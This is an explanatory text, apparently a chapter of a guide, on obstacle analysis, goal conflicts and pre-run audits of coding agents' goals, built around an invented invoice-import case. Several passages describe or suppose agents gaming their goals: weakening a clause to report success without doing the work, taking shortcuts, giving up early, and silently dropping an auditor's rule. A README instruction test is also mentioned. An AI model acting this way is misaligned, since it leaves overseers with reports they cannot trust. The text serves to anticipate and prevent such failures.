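An analyst can stop refining an obstacle once it is precise enough for them to judge whether it could happen and choose a response. For an ambulance service, van Lamsweerde and Letier needed to know only that the vehicle location system might report a wrong position, not why. They recommend an exhaustive search for obstacles to safety and security goals, and a shorter one for less important goals.

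### The London Ambulance failures of 1992

London's new computer system for dispatching ambulances failed twice, in October and November 1992. Van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed the system's goals from the public inquiry's report, derived obstacles to the most specific goals, and compared those obstacles with what had gone wrong.

Several of the matches concern people rather than software. The software allocated an ambulance to each incident and sent the order to a printer at its station. One goal was for the crew to take the allocated ambulance. Its obstacles included a different ambulance taking the order, and in 1992 crews did take different vehicles from the ones allocated. Another goal was for crews to confirm on a terminal in the vehicle that they had set out. Its obstacles included crews forgetting to confirm or pressing the wrong button, and in 1992 some crews didn't press the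 buttons and others pressed them in the wrong order. Radio black spots and congestion also blocked messages. Even a dispatch program that followed its specification perfectly would have had inaccurate records of which ambulances were free.

The obstacles covered the problems in both failures and many that never occurred. For example, van Lamsweerde and Letier listed five ways the software could fail when sending an order to a station, such as sending it to the wrong station or with the wrong destination. Only one of the five matched an event in 1992, when an order never went out because no telephone line was free.

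This is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been, because Van Lamsweerde and Letier took their goals from the same report that described the failures, so they knew what the analysis ought to find. They claim only that handling these obstacles would have forced the engineers to raise the right issues. The case does show that much of the search concerns things a programmer can't see in the code, such as which vehicle a crew prefers to drive.

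### Resolving an obstacle

Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe several responses to the obstacle of an ambulance taking an order meant for another. The service could *prevent* this with a system that stops an ambulance from leaving the station unless its own terminal shows an order. It could *substitute* a different goal and *reassign* the decision by sending orders that name no vehicle and letting the crews choose. It could change the domain by leaving the incident's location off the printed order, so that only the terminal in the right ambulance shows it, though this would be risky if terminals often broke down. It could *reduce* the obstacle by rewarding crews who take the right vehicle. Or it could *tolerate* the swap and limit its effects by having the crew tell the radio operator, who then corrects the record.

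An analyst can also *weaken* the goal until the obstacle no longer defeats it. For example, "Every mobilised ambulance reaches the incident" is too ideal because ambulances break down, so the weaker version covers only ambulances that don't break down on the way. This doesn't help a patient whose ambulance breaks down, so van Lamsweerde and Letier carry the change through to the related goals. Every reported incident must now get an ambulance that doesn't break down before it arrives, and someone must then work out how to achieve that.

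All of these responses are available in the invented invoice case:

| Response | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Prevent | The import refuses a file that it has already processed |
| Substitute the goal | The bank sends transactions in batches overnight, so that few remain to import in the morning |
| Reassign | The program that launches the import also launches the backup, once the invoices are out |
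| Weaken the goal | The goal requires invoices at 7:00 only on mornings when the file arrives by 6:45 |
| Reduce | The import's limit falls from 12 minutes to 8, so a file that is 4 minutes late still leaves enough time |
| Tolerate | When the file is late, the staff get a warning, and their invoices appear within 15 minutes of its arrival |

Refusing a repeated file and making the import faster are the only two of these that the coding agent could carry out within src/import. The others need the bank, the finance staff or whoever runs the backup. A faster import also helps with more than one obstacle, because it leaves time to spare on mornings when the backup overruns. Van Lamsweerde and Letier prefer a response that resolves more obstacles at a similar cost.

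When an agent revises its own goal, weakening is the response that most needs checking. The agent can add one clause to the goal, do no work on the import, and truthfully report that the obstacle no longer defeats the goal, even though the finance staff still have no invoices at 7:00 on those mornings. Only the people who wanted the original goal can decide whether the weaker one is good enough.

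Van Lamsweerde and Letier advise against choosing a response to an obstacle too early, because the obstacle may turn out to defeat other goals as well. A new goal that resolves an obstacle can also conflict with existing goals, so it needs to be checked against them.

### Estimating how often the goal will fail

Suppose, in the invented case, that the bank's file is too late on 2 percent of mornings, the backup clashes with the import on 3 percent, and the bank sends the file twice on 1 percent. Assume that these events are independent and that any one of them defeats the goal. The finance staff then have correct invoices at 7:00 with probability

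0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.941.

The goal fails on about 15 of 250 working mornings. Together, the obstacles cause more than one failure a month, although each looks rare enough to ignore.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2013), in *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles*, turn this kind of calculation into a method for ranking obstacles. People who know the domain estimate the probability of each of the most specific obstacles, ideally from past records. The analyst combines these figures to get the probability that each goal will hold, and compares it with the minimum that someone has set. The shortfall is the severity of the violation:

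severity = required probability − estimated probability

The method also relaxes the definition of an obstacle to include any condition that might defeat the goal. A bank file that arrives at 6:50 is an obstacle because the invoices won't appear until 7:05 if every step takes its full allowance, though a quick import could still have them ready by 7:00.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde use illustrative figures for an ambulance service that must reach the scene within 14 minutes in 95 percent of cases. A crew is in an unfamiliar area 20 percent of the time, and its satellite navigation isn't working 10 percent of the time. When both happen, the crew gets lost in 95 percent of cases, so the overall chance of getting lost is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019, or 1.9 percent. A further 2 percent of ambulances get stuck in traffic, and 0.5 percent break down. After adding the chances of failure at earlier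 steps, such as allocating an ambulance, they estimate that the service would meet the time limit in 92.8 percent of cases, 2.2 percentage points short of the standard.

Recalculating the result for every combination of obstacles shows which to fix first. None of the three (getting lost, traffic and breakdowns) would push the service below the 95 percent standard on its own. Getting lost and traffic together would bring it down to 93.2 percent, while the other two pairs would each miss the standard by less than half a point. The service should therefore deal with getting lost and traffic first.

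The same exercise works for the invented import. If the finance staff can accept failures on 5 mornings out of 250, the goal must hold on 98 percent of mornings.

| Obstacles removed | Mornings on which the goal holds |
|---|---|
| None | 94.1% |
| Resent file | 95.1% |
| Late file | 96.0% |
| Backup clash | 97.0% |
| Late file and resent file | 97.0% |
| Backup clash and resent file | 98.0% |
| Backup clash and late file | 99.0% |

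No single fix is enough. Moving the backup helps most and is probably also the easiest, since it only requires changing the company's own schedule. The user then also has to deal with one of the other two obstacles.

The ranking treats all failures as equally bad, but they may not be. Late invoices annoy the finance staff, whereas duplicate invoices could reach customers. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde allow for this by weighting goals by priority. With enough weight on correctness, the resent file would move from last place to first.

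The independence assumption may also be wrong, because trouble at the bank could both delay a file and cause the bank to send it twice. If every morning with a resent file also had a late one, the goal would hold on 95.1 percent of mornings instead of 94.1.

The estimates can be far off. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering*, point out that how often an obstacle will occur is itself uncertain. A user who remembers one late file in the past 50 mornings might write down 2 percent, but that record is compatible with a true rate well below 1 percent or as high as 10 percent. Rough figures like these are good enough to put a 3 percent obstacle ahead of one that happens once in ten years, but not to tell whether a 2 percent obstacle is worse than a 1 percent one.

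Larger systems have too many combinations of obstacles to try them all. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde also analysed a carpooling service and identified 98 obstacles, 63 of them at the most specific level. Those 63 have more than nine quintillion combinations, so an analyst would need a faster algorithm that looks for the worst combinations of each size. A coding task with five or ten obstacles has few enough combinations to try them all.

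### Asking a model to attack its own goal

Trail of Bits' engineers do an informal obstacle analysis when they ask Codex to look for shortcuts in its own draft goal. A shortcut is one kind of obstacle, because it lets the agent meet the goal's wording without doing the work.

Rewording an instruction doesn't always rule out a shortcut, so the Trail of Bits engineers built aicov to record what Codex has read. The tool shows which lines Codex opened, but not whether it understood them. Codex also sometimes reported "no bugs found". Trail of Bits treats that as an intermediate result, so its engineers write into the goal that the agent must keep looking. This prevents it from giving up early, but if the code doesn't contain the kind of bug the agent is looking for, the agent can't meet the goal and may search until its budget runs out.

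The engineers add to the list of excluded shortcuts as they discover new ones, which suggests that Codex doesn't foresee them all. They don't report how many shortcuts Codex found in advance and how many they found only after a run.

The wording of the request also narrows the search, because a model asked to look for laziness will think about how an agent might behave badly. In the invented invoice case, it might suggest that an agent could skip rows to save time, and the goal should rule that out. But a late file, an overrunning backup and a resent file would all defeat the goal even if the agent worked perfectly. The user should ask separately what could go wrong if the agent does everything right.

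Even then, the model can work backwards only through facts it knows or can guess. It may well guess that a bank file could be late, since files often are, but it can't learn from src/import when this company's backup usually ends. And if it still believes the staging file is typical, it has no reason to list the real file's size as an obstacle.

A second model in a fresh session may not start from that belief, but it doesn't have the backup schedule either. The missing facts have to come from people and records. The user can have the model end its search by writing a question for each assumption in the goal, along with what must be true for the assumption to hold and who would know. Someone in operations could answer "What else uses the database between 6:45 and 7:00?" in a minute. Records of past failures also help because they include obstacles that nobody would have thought of.

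### Deriving obstacles from failed tests

Engineers can also find obstacles by running the system under many conditions and seeing when it fails. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) presents REAL, a framework that does this for systems built on machine learning. A program generates scenarios and runs them in a simulator. Engineers group the failures by pattern and add each pattern to a KAOS goal model as an obstacle. They then decide whether to change the training data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirements.

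REAL distinguishes between valid and spurious failures, which is its equivalent of the domain-consistency condition. In the demonstration, a simulated car had to brake for pedestrians. Bennaceur and colleagues counted failures in moderate fog as valid, because the car might well meet it on the road. Failures in extreme fog were spurious, because the car wasn't meant to handle those conditions, and they showed that someone needed to state its limits. In the invented invoice case, a failure on 50 million rows would be spurious if the bank could never send that many.

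The original detector consistently recognised children with too little confidence for the car to brake. Bennaceur and colleagues recorded this obstacle to the goal as a pedestrian who appears too small in the camera image. After they trained the detector on 1,000 more examples of children, the collision rate in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100 percent to zero in normal weather. In a separate fix that required no retraining, they made the car brake gently when the detector was 30 percent confident and fully above 85 percent. This reduced collisions with children from 100 percent to 8 percent (2 of 25 runs).

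These are small experiments in a simulator, and the researchers acknowledge that the results don't isolate what REAL contributes beyond the repairs, which are standard techniques. The researchers also don't claim to find every failure, because the program can vary only the conditions someone has specified. Its scenarios included fog because the researchers had made weather a variable. A coding agent could likewise generate hundreds of test mornings for the invoice import, with different file sizes and arrival times, without ever including a backup.

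### Deciding in advance when an agent should stop

*Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) applies obstacle analysis to AI agents that act without supervision, such as one that reminds an elderly person to take medicine. Engineers decide before deployment which response the agent may use at each level of risk. The agent carries on at low risk, but at higher risk it may have to interrupt its work or accept a weaker goal. At a critical level, it gives up the goal and calls a person.

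The level depends on a regret score:

regret = min(1, P × S / T)

The score is P × S / T. P grows with the number of times the agent has prompted the person, S measures how slowly or unwillingly the person responds, and T is a trust level that starts at 1 and falls. In one example, a resident who takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a prompt instead of the expected 5 has an S of 1.58. After five prompts, P is about 0.212 and T has fallen to 0.6, so the score is 0.212 × 1.58 / 0.6, or about 0.56, which is below the threshold of 0.6 at which the agent must change its behaviour.

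Almohammadi and colleagues ran 100 simulations in which the agent's sensor froze without warning. None ended in an undetected failure when the agent used the regret score, compared with 96 percent when it relied on the sensor alone. The comparison was bound to favour the score because the alternative depended entirely on a broken sensor. They also applied the score to existing records of seven language models facing harmful requests. It raised one model's refusal rate from 84.1 to 90.9 percent, but helped only the two models that already refused more than 80 percent of the time.

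The score would be of little use in an unattended coding run because it depends on the reactions of a person who isn't there. Deciding on responses in advance is still useful, though. In the invented case, the user could decide that an import must stop and alert someone if it receives the same file twice, so that the agent doesn't have to invent a rule during the run.

### Checklists as a cheaper alternative to formal analysis

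The method doesn't require users to write temporal logic, which few will do to speed up an import. Van Lamsweerde reserves formal analysis for the critical parts of a model, "only when and where needed". In the London Ambulance case, he and Letier sometimes found the useful obstacle just by negating the goal.

They also offer rules of thumb that suggest what kinds of obstacle to consider. The questions here apply them to the invented import:

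| If the goal depends on... | Consider whether... | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | It could be missing, late, wrong, out of date or confused with something else | Could the import read yesterday's file, or mistake cents for euros? |
| A resource | It could be unavailable, late or out of order | Could something else be using the database at 6:46? |
| A message | It could get lost, go to the wrong place or arrive damaged | Could only half of the file arrive? |
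| A response to an event | The response could be missing, late or wrong | Could the launching program fail to notice the file? |
| A condition that has to last | It could end too soon | Could the database connection drop halfway through? |

Almohammadi and colleagues suggest another useful question for a workshop: "How could the system succeed functionally but fail ethically or safely?" The import, for example, could finish in 8 minutes but bill some customers twice.

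Van Lamsweerde and Letier warn that their informal rules of thumb for finding obstacles are much less accurate than the formal techniques and don't guarantee a complete set. Their one comparison uses a program for scheduling meetings, for which Colin Potts, who introduced the idea of obstacles, had informally found 17. The formal techniques found those and about a dozen more, so the informal search had found roughly three-fifths of the combined list. This is a single case, reported by the people who developed the formal techniques, and the extra dozen may not have been equally important. Finding three-fifths of the obstacles is still a good result for an afternoon with a checklist, unless the remaining ones could injure someone.

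Software can do some of the formal work. Van Lamsweerde describes a technique in which one program searches for two sequences of events, one that breaks the goal and one that satisfies it, and a second program infers the condition that separates them. In the sequence that broke the goal of mobilising an ambulance by phone, the software allocated an ambulance but the crew ignored the call, so the inferred obstacle was an unresponsive crew. The search was then run again with the added assumption that the crew would respond, and it found an ambulance that wasn't ready. This repeats until the set of obstacles is complete for the known domain properties. A person still has to choose among the candidate obstacles and supply missing facts.

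A coding agent can also apply the checklist to every clause of its draft within minutes, so the remaining work mostly takes people's time. Users can reduce that time by starting with the obstacles that would do the most harm and sending each question to the person most likely to know the answer.

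## Finding goals that cannot all be met

Obstacle analysis examines one goal at a time, so two goals can each pass it and still conflict. For example, a mine's pump must be on when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and off when there is methane in the air, because the motor could ignite the gas. The pump's controller can usually meet both goals, but not when high water and methane occur together.

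### Contradiction and divergence

Goals contradict each other if no possible course of events satisfies them all. If one goal required a pump to be always on and another required it to be always off, an engineer would probably notice. In *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998) also studied a weaker kind of conflict, which they called *divergence*. Divergent goals are compatible in general but cannot all be met if a particular circumstance, called the *boundary condition*, occurs, and it must be one that could occur. Van Lamsweerde (2001) writes in *Building Formal Requirements Models for Reliable Software* that divergence is frequent in practice and that contradiction is a special case of it.

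An ordinary consistency check finds only contradictions. It passes a set of goals if at least one course of events satisfies them all, so the goals for a mine can pass just because they can all be met when the water is never high.

Let G₁, …, Gₙ be the goals, Dom the domain properties and B a candidate circumstance. B is a boundary condition if it meets three conditions:

- Inconsistency: G₁, …, Gₙ, B, Dom ⊨ false
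- Minimality: without any one of the goals, the others are consistent with B and Dom
- Non-triviality: B is not simply ¬(G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The mine pump's goals, leaving out the one time step that the published version gives the pump to react, are:

HighWater ⇒ PumpOn

Methane ⇒ ¬PumpOn

The boundary condition is ◊(HighWater ∧ Methane). When high water and methane occur together, the pump would have to be on and off at once. If the engineers drop the methane goal, the pump can run, and if they drop the high-water goal, it can stop. The condition is also informative because it specifies the state of the water and the air in which the goals conflict. The statement "at some point, one of the goals fails" would pass the first two tests, but engineers couldn't use it to predict when the goals will conflict.

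Minimality excludes unrelated goals from a divergence. Suppose the mine also had to keep its lights on. The three goals together would be inconsistent when water and methane are both high, but the other two would still conflict without the lighting goal, so it isn't part of the divergence.

### Why a search for obstacles misses a divergence

An obstacle is a boundary condition for a single goal. The inconsistency condition then means that the goal fails whenever B occurs, which is the definition of obstruction. Dropping the goal leaves B and the domain properties, so minimality requires only that B can occur given those properties.

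With two or more goals, minimality means that B is compatible with each goal on its own, so a boundary condition is never an obstacle to any one of the conflicting goals. A user could list every obstacle to "the pump is on when the water is high" without listing methane, because methane doesn't stop a pump from running. To find the conflict, the user has to consider the goals together.

### How programs find boundary conditions

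Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier provided three patterns. An engineer matches the goals and domain properties to a pattern and reads off the boundary condition. One pattern has this form:

- Goal: P ⇒ ◊Q
- Goal: R ⇒ □¬S
- Domain property: Q ⇒ S
- Boundary condition: ◊(P ∧ R)

Suppose a shop must eventually email a receipt for every order (P ⇒ ◊Q) and must never again email a customer who has unsubscribed (R ⇒ □¬S). Emailing a receipt means emailing the customer (Q ⇒ S), so the shop cannot meet both goals if a customer orders and unsubscribes at the same moment.

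Patterns work only for goals of the right form. *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016) automated the search for conflicts among a much wider range of goals. Its program builds a tableau, a graph of all the courses of events that satisfy the goals and domain properties. It splits each goal into what must be true now and what must be true afterwards, then follows every possibility. It deletes impossible states, such as one where the pump is both on and off, and states from which a required event can never happen. If nothing is left, the goals contradict each other.

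If something is left, the program looks for candidate conditions that would force events out of the graph or postpone a required event forever. A logic solver then discards any candidates that fail the tests for inconsistency and minimality. On the pattern above, the program found four boundary conditions. One covers a customer who unsubscribes and then immediately orders, a case the pattern's own condition leaves out.

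The results can be hard to use. For the mine pump, the program produced a longer candidate than "high water and methane", and Degiovanni and colleagues call it more general. But without the one-step delay, it reduces to "methane with the pump on, or high water with the pump off", which means only that one of the goals has already failed. The program checks for trivial answers by comparing only the form of the formulas, so it can miss a trivial answer written in different notation.

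The program took between half a second and 12 seconds on each of the six case studies. For a railway crossing, where trains and cars must never collide and the gate must be closed when a train approaches, it proposed five candidate boundary conditions and kept one, which covers several dangerous situations, including an open gate as a train approaches. For the London Ambulance Service, the one boundary condition it found contains 42 basic statements and 58 logical connectives, which makes it too complex for most people to read and decide what to do. The method also misses some boundary conditions because it generates only formulas that refer to time.

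Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018), in *A Genetic Algorithm for Goal-Conflict Identification*, tried a search modelled on evolution. It starts with all the fragments of the goals and domain properties, together with their negations. It then combines and alters them at random for 50 generations, keeping the formulas with the highest scores:

score = 1 if B is inconsistent with the goals + the share of goals whose removal restores consistency + 0.5 if B is not trivial + 1 / length of B

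A valid boundary condition therefore scores just over 2.5, and shorter ones score higher.

The researchers ran the algorithm ten times on each of 16 specifications, and it found at least one boundary condition for every specification. For the mine pump, all ten runs succeeded, in an average of 2 seconds. For the London Ambulance Service, only three of the ten runs succeeded, after about 26 minutes on average, so a run that finds nothing is poor evidence that the goals are compatible. The algorithm could also handle specifications that were too large for the tableau method to analyse within three hours. One of these, for a computer chip's communication system, had 21 goals, and successful runs took about two hours on average to find a first answer. But the tableau method was much faster for the ambulance service, where it needed only 12 seconds.

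Later researchers have had to deal with too many boundary conditions. *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* (2021) presents a way to select a contrasting set, because resolving a large number of them takes a lot of effort. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) also describes efforts to reduce redundancy. *Goal-Conflict likelihood assessment using Model Counting* (2018) estimates how likely and how severe each conflict is, so that engineers can start with the worst.

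All these programs need goals written in temporal logic, but a coding agent writes its goal in prose. A language model could translate the prose, but if it mistranslated a clause, the program could report a conflict that isn't in the original goal. For a goal with only a handful of clauses, it is easier to check each pair for situations where both clauses apply and require incompatible things.

### When the invoices and the log compete for time

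Suppose the invented invoice import has a second goal: it must log every rejected row before it counts as finished. A rejected row is a transaction that the import can't turn into an invoice, perhaps because the customer number is missing. The production import takes 9 minutes, and each log entry takes another 0.05 seconds. That leaves 6 of the 15 available minutes for logging, which is enough for

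(15 − 9) × 60 / 0.05 = 7,200 rejected rows.

The boundary condition is that the import rejects more than 7,200 rows, or 3.6 percent of the file. Dropping either goal would remove the conflict, since the invoices would be ready at 6:54 if the import skipped the logging, and the import could take as long as the log needed if there were no deadline. The figure of 7,200 also assumes that the import starts at once and that the screens show the invoices immediately. The improved draft limits the import to 12 minutes, which leaves only 3 minutes for logging, so the goals conflict above 3,600 rejected rows.

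On a morning with 100 rejected rows, logging takes 5 seconds and nobody notices a conflict. If the bank changed its date format and the import rejected 20,000 rows, logging would take 16 minutes 40 seconds, and the import would finish just before 7:11. The completion check wouldn't reveal the conflict unless the test file contained thousands of bad rows.

Before choosing between the goals, the user should check whether the conditions that make them conflict can be changed. If writing log entries in batches cut the time for each to 0.005 seconds, the limit would rise to 72,000 rejected rows, which may be more than the import will ever have.

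But suppose the agent may not change anything outside src/import, and the logging code is outside it. The deadline, the log and the restriction on files then conflict, although any two of them are compatible. For example, the agent could meet the deadline and complete the log if it were allowed to rewrite the logging code. A user who compared the clauses only in pairs would miss this conflict. With the logging goal added, the improved draft has five clauses, which make ten pairs and ten groups of three, few enough for a model to check in minutes.

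### Choosing which goal gives way

One of van Lamsweerde's examples, from the Bay Area Rapid Transit system around San Francisco, shows how to weaken a goal no more than necessary. When the control system tells a train to hold its speed or accelerate, it sends a commanded speed. For safety, the commanded speed may exceed the train's actual speed by no more than a margin that depends on the distance to whatever is ahead. For a smooth ride, it must exceed the actual speed by more than 7 miles per hour. The goals conflict whenever the safety margin is 7 miles per hour or less. Van Lamsweerde leaves the safety goal unchanged and makes this boundary condition an exception to the smooth-ride goal, which still applies in all other cases.

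The user in the invented invoice case has at least three choices. The last column assumes that the import rejects 20,000 rows.

| Choice | Addition to the written goal | Result that morning |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit priority | If there isn't time for both, the invoices come first and logging stops at 7:00 | Invoices on time, but 12,800 rows missing from the log |
| Weaker deadline | If the import rejects more than 7,200 rows, the invoices may appear as late as 7:15 | A complete log, and invoices at about 7:11 |
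| Later logging | The import counts as finished once the invoices are out, and it completes the log by 7:30 | Invoices at 6:54, and a complete log at about 7:11 |

Logging later looks best because the staff get their invoices on time and the log is eventually complete. Whether it is acceptable depends on why somebody wanted the logging rule. If an accountant uses the log to decide whether the invoices are complete enough to send, a log that arrives at 7:11 may be too late. The user therefore has to find out the reason for the second goal as well as the first, and may have to ask someone else.

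The weaker deadline still needs a limit for mornings when the exception applies. If the exception were only "unless the import rejects more than 7,200 rows", the invoices could appear at noon on those mornings without violating the goal.

### Two outcomes in one goal

Goals can also compete for the agent's effort. Trail of Bits repeatedly had this problem when its engineers asked Codex both to find bugs and to achieve high coverage, meaning to examine as much of the code as possible. In the audit of zlib, a compression library, Codex kept fuzzing the areas it had found first, feeding them large numbers of unusual inputs, and never reached the rest. When the engineers added coverage requirements to the goal, Codex concentrated on coverage and its search for vulnerabilities became lacklustre.

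An agent with unlimited time could pursue both high coverage and bug finding, but the two compete when time or tokens run short. The goal didn't state how much of either would be enough, so the agent had to decide how to divide its effort, and it favoured one at the expense of the other.

The engineers responded by giving each agent one outcome. They first had Codex search the whole codebase for the five most promising attack surfaces, the places where an attacker could reach the code. They then started a separate /goal session to find bugs in each one, plus an open-ended session to explore the parts that no other agent was covering. Dividing the work this way provided the coverage, so no agent had to trade it off against finding bugs. They report that this worked "drastically better" but give no figures.

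This remedy works when the outcomes can be pursued separately. It wouldn't help with the invented invoice import, because the deadline and the logging rule apply to the same program. If one agent made the import faster and another added the logging, each could meet its goal, but the combined import would still be late on a morning with 20,000 rejected rows.

### When the agent settles a clash silently

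A coding agent that notices the invoice conflict could pick any of the three options without telling anyone. It might move the logging to a background job, pass every test and report success. The user would find out much later, perhaps when someone looked for a log entry that hadn't been written yet. If the agent doesn't notice the conflict, the order of steps in its code determines which goal fails.

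A silent choice is most dangerous when the conflict is between the user and people the agent didn't interview. Suppose, in the invented case, that the company's auditor wrote the logging rule in a project file. The auditor isn't involved in the interview, the approval or the completion check. If the agent drops the rule to meet the user's deadline, nobody in the process has a reason to object. Over many conflicts, such choices will tend to favour the people in the conversation.

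Developers train models to prioritize conflicting instructions by source, with the system message first, then the user, then text read through a tool. This training could make the problem worse. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that two existing training sets lacked conflicts between whole tasks. They made 9,544 examples in which a system message and a user message each tell the model to process the other. After training on these, two small open models followed the higher-priority instruction more reliably in other kinds of task. Their performance under conflict, as a percentage of their performance without conflict, rose by 34.3 and 19.4 percentage points.

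In one test, a user asked the model to analyse a code repository whose README file contained an instruction to run an installer. The original model tried to run the installer, while the trained model summarised the repository and asked first. Asking first is the right response to a stray or malicious instruction. But the agent also reads the auditor's rule from a file, so a model trained this way may rank that rule below the user's request for speed, even if the company would rank it higher.

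The training also helps only once somebody has found the circumstance in which two goals clash and decided whose goal matters more. The user can ask the agent to report every conflict it finds, including when it would arise, whose goal would give way and who could decide. The user can then put the auditor's rule in the written goal, with a priority the auditor has agreed to. Writing the priority in advance also makes it harder for the agent to cite a conflict during the run as a reason to weaken a requirement.

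### ArgRE's record of arguments

In *ArgRE*, Cheng, Kim and colleagues (April 2026) have language models negotiate such conflicts and keep a record of the arguments. Five agents each represent one concern: safety, efficiency, sustainability, security and privacy, or ethics and compliance. A sixth coordinates them. The five agents read the same project description and propose requirements separately. A program picks out pairs of requirements with similar wording, and a model labels each pair as redundant, competing for a limited resource, or logically incompatible. The agents then argue about the conflicts for up to three rounds.

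In the example, a self-driving car combines data from several sensors. The safety agent proposes allowing 500 milliseconds for this, so that the car can verify the result. The efficiency agent objects that the car plans its movements every 30 milliseconds. The safety agent then splits the work into a fast path and a thorough one, and the efficiency agent adds conditions. They settle on a fast path that takes at most 30 milliseconds and covers at least 99 percent of cases, a thorough path that runs separately for anomalies and takes at most 500 milliseconds, and a fallback. A system that simply merged the two proposals might have chosen about 100 milliseconds, which is too slow for the planner and shorter than the safety agent proposed.

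ArgRE records each proposal, objection and revision as an argument, and notes which arguments attack which. It accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if accepted arguments defeat all its attackers. Someone can later use this record to trace why the car no longer allows 500 milliseconds for every case.

In this example, the accepted arguments defeat every objection to the original 500-millisecond proposal, so under the rule ArgRE accepts that proposal again alongside the compromise that replaced it. A later step merges the two and keeps the compromise as the working requirement.

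Cheng and colleagues tested ArgRE on five projects, including the self-driving car and a cash machine, using the small model GPT-4o mini. Three raters scored how well the system justified its decisions on 21 requirements. ArgRE averaged 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.07 for a version without the formal arguments. ArgRE's higher score is unsurprising because the raters saw its argument records but only a list of requirements for the other version. The raters also agreed only weakly with one another (0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement). Only 41 percent of the accepted requirements had a complete trace back to the original proposal.

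The final requirements covered 84.7 percent of the applicable clauses in safety and security standards, compared with 98.2 percent without the formal arguments, though the difference was not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the gap to cases where ArgRE drops an early version of a requirement and the later version omits something the early one covered. A user who lets agents negotiate a goal should therefore compare the result with the original requests.

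ArgRE is also weaker at finding conflicts than at recording them. Its first filter looks for similar wording, so it could miss a conflict between "invoices on screen at 7:00" and "log every rejected row", which have almost no words in common. A separate model looks for conflicts between requirements from different negotiations. In the main experiment it added none, because the researchers accepted only conflicts reported with at least 85 percent confidence. At 50 percent it added 18 for the car, but they didn't check how many of those were real. They also don't claim that the arguments represent real people's disagreements, and an agent that argues for security can't report what the company's auditor uses the log for.

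ArgRE's handling of conflicts that negotiation leaves open may be its most useful part for a coding agent. When the researchers added another round of argument between different negotiations, the car's fast path clashed with a limit on power consumption. Under a cautious rule, ArgRE accepted neither requirement and flagged the gap for a person. Under a rule that ranked safety first, efficiency second and sustainability third, it kept the fast path and put off the power limit. The cautious rule suits the time before a run, when the user can still answer questions, but once the user has left, the agent needs a ranking that someone has already approved.

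## Reviewing and approving the goal before the run

By this point the user has a draft goal, a completion check, and a list of obstacles and conflicts, some unresolved. In the goal audit, the user or another reviewer goes through these and decides whether the agent may start.

Engineers call this validation. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, defines validation as ensuring that a specification and the finished system meet people's needs. Verification gives evidence that the system meets its specification. An evaluator that applies a completion check does only verification. One reason to spend scarce attention on the goal's text is that an error in a specification carries over into every program an agent generates from it, as *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

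### The audit in eight steps

| Step | What the reviewer needs to see | What should block the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the purpose without reading the draft | The interview transcript or the reviewer's own notes | The reviewer can't name who needs what, and by when |
| 2. Compare that statement with the draft | Both texts | The agent could meet the draft and miss the purpose, or a clause serves no known purpose |
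| 3. Read the assumptions | Each assumption, and who can confirm it | Nobody has confirmed an assumption that the purpose depends on |
| 4. Classify concrete examples | Five to ten possible outcomes on which sensible readings of the draft differ | The draft allows an outcome the reviewer rejects, or nobody knows whether an outcome is acceptable |
| 5. Inspect the completion check | The commands, the data, the machine, and the results on the unchanged project | The whole check passes before any work, accepts a result the reviewer rejects, or is open to editing by the agent |
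| 6. Decide the open obstacles and conflicts | When each would arise, the proposed response, and whose goal gives way | The draft leaves a decision to the agent, or weakens a goal without the consent of the people who wanted it |
| 7. Set limits and stopping points | The agent's permissions, its budget, and any action that nobody could undo | The agent could do something irreversible without asking, or would carry on after the goal became impossible |
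| 8. Record the approval | The final text, word for word | The text has changed since the review, or nobody has explicitly approved it |

The first step takes a minute, because the reviewer writes only one sentence. In the invented invoice case, a reviewer who wrote "the finance staff have correct invoices on screen at 7:00" and then opened the agent's first draft would see that it contained no deadline. A reviewer who read the draft first might think that five minutes sounded fast and not notice the missing deadline.

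*E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole codebases, has a useful rule for the fifth step. The specification must state every behaviour the tests check, unless it follows from a convention of the field, and the tests must exercise every behaviour the specification describes. A reviewer can apply this rule by pairing clauses with checks. Nobody will verify a clause that has no check, and the agent may do unwanted work to pass a check that has no clause.

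When a step blocks the run, the reviewer can often resolve the problem by asking one person one question. The agent then revises the clause, and the reviewer repeats the steps that the new wording affects.

### What people miss when they read a plan

People who only read a plan are not very good at telling whether it is sound. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an assistant based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The assistant's plan was correct for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three. About half the participants could edit the plans, and the rest could only read them. On average, those who could only read the plans trusted the flawed ones about 87 percent of the time, the same rate as for the correct ones.

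One of the flawed plans put two currency transactions into a single step. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it missed a transaction and never completed the task for anyone who couldn't edit the plan. Between 80 and 89 percent of those people had trusted it. Editing raised the success rate from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. But on an alarm-setting task where the plan was already correct, the success rate was about 92 percent among people who couldn't edit the plan and 78 percent among those who could. Rewriting a clause can therefore introduce a new fault, which is why the audit repeats steps after an edit.

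These were online workers working with an unfamiliar plan format, and GPT-3.5 is an old model. People reviewing a goal for their own project know far more about what they want. But newer models write more convincingly, so the remaining faults may be harder to spot.

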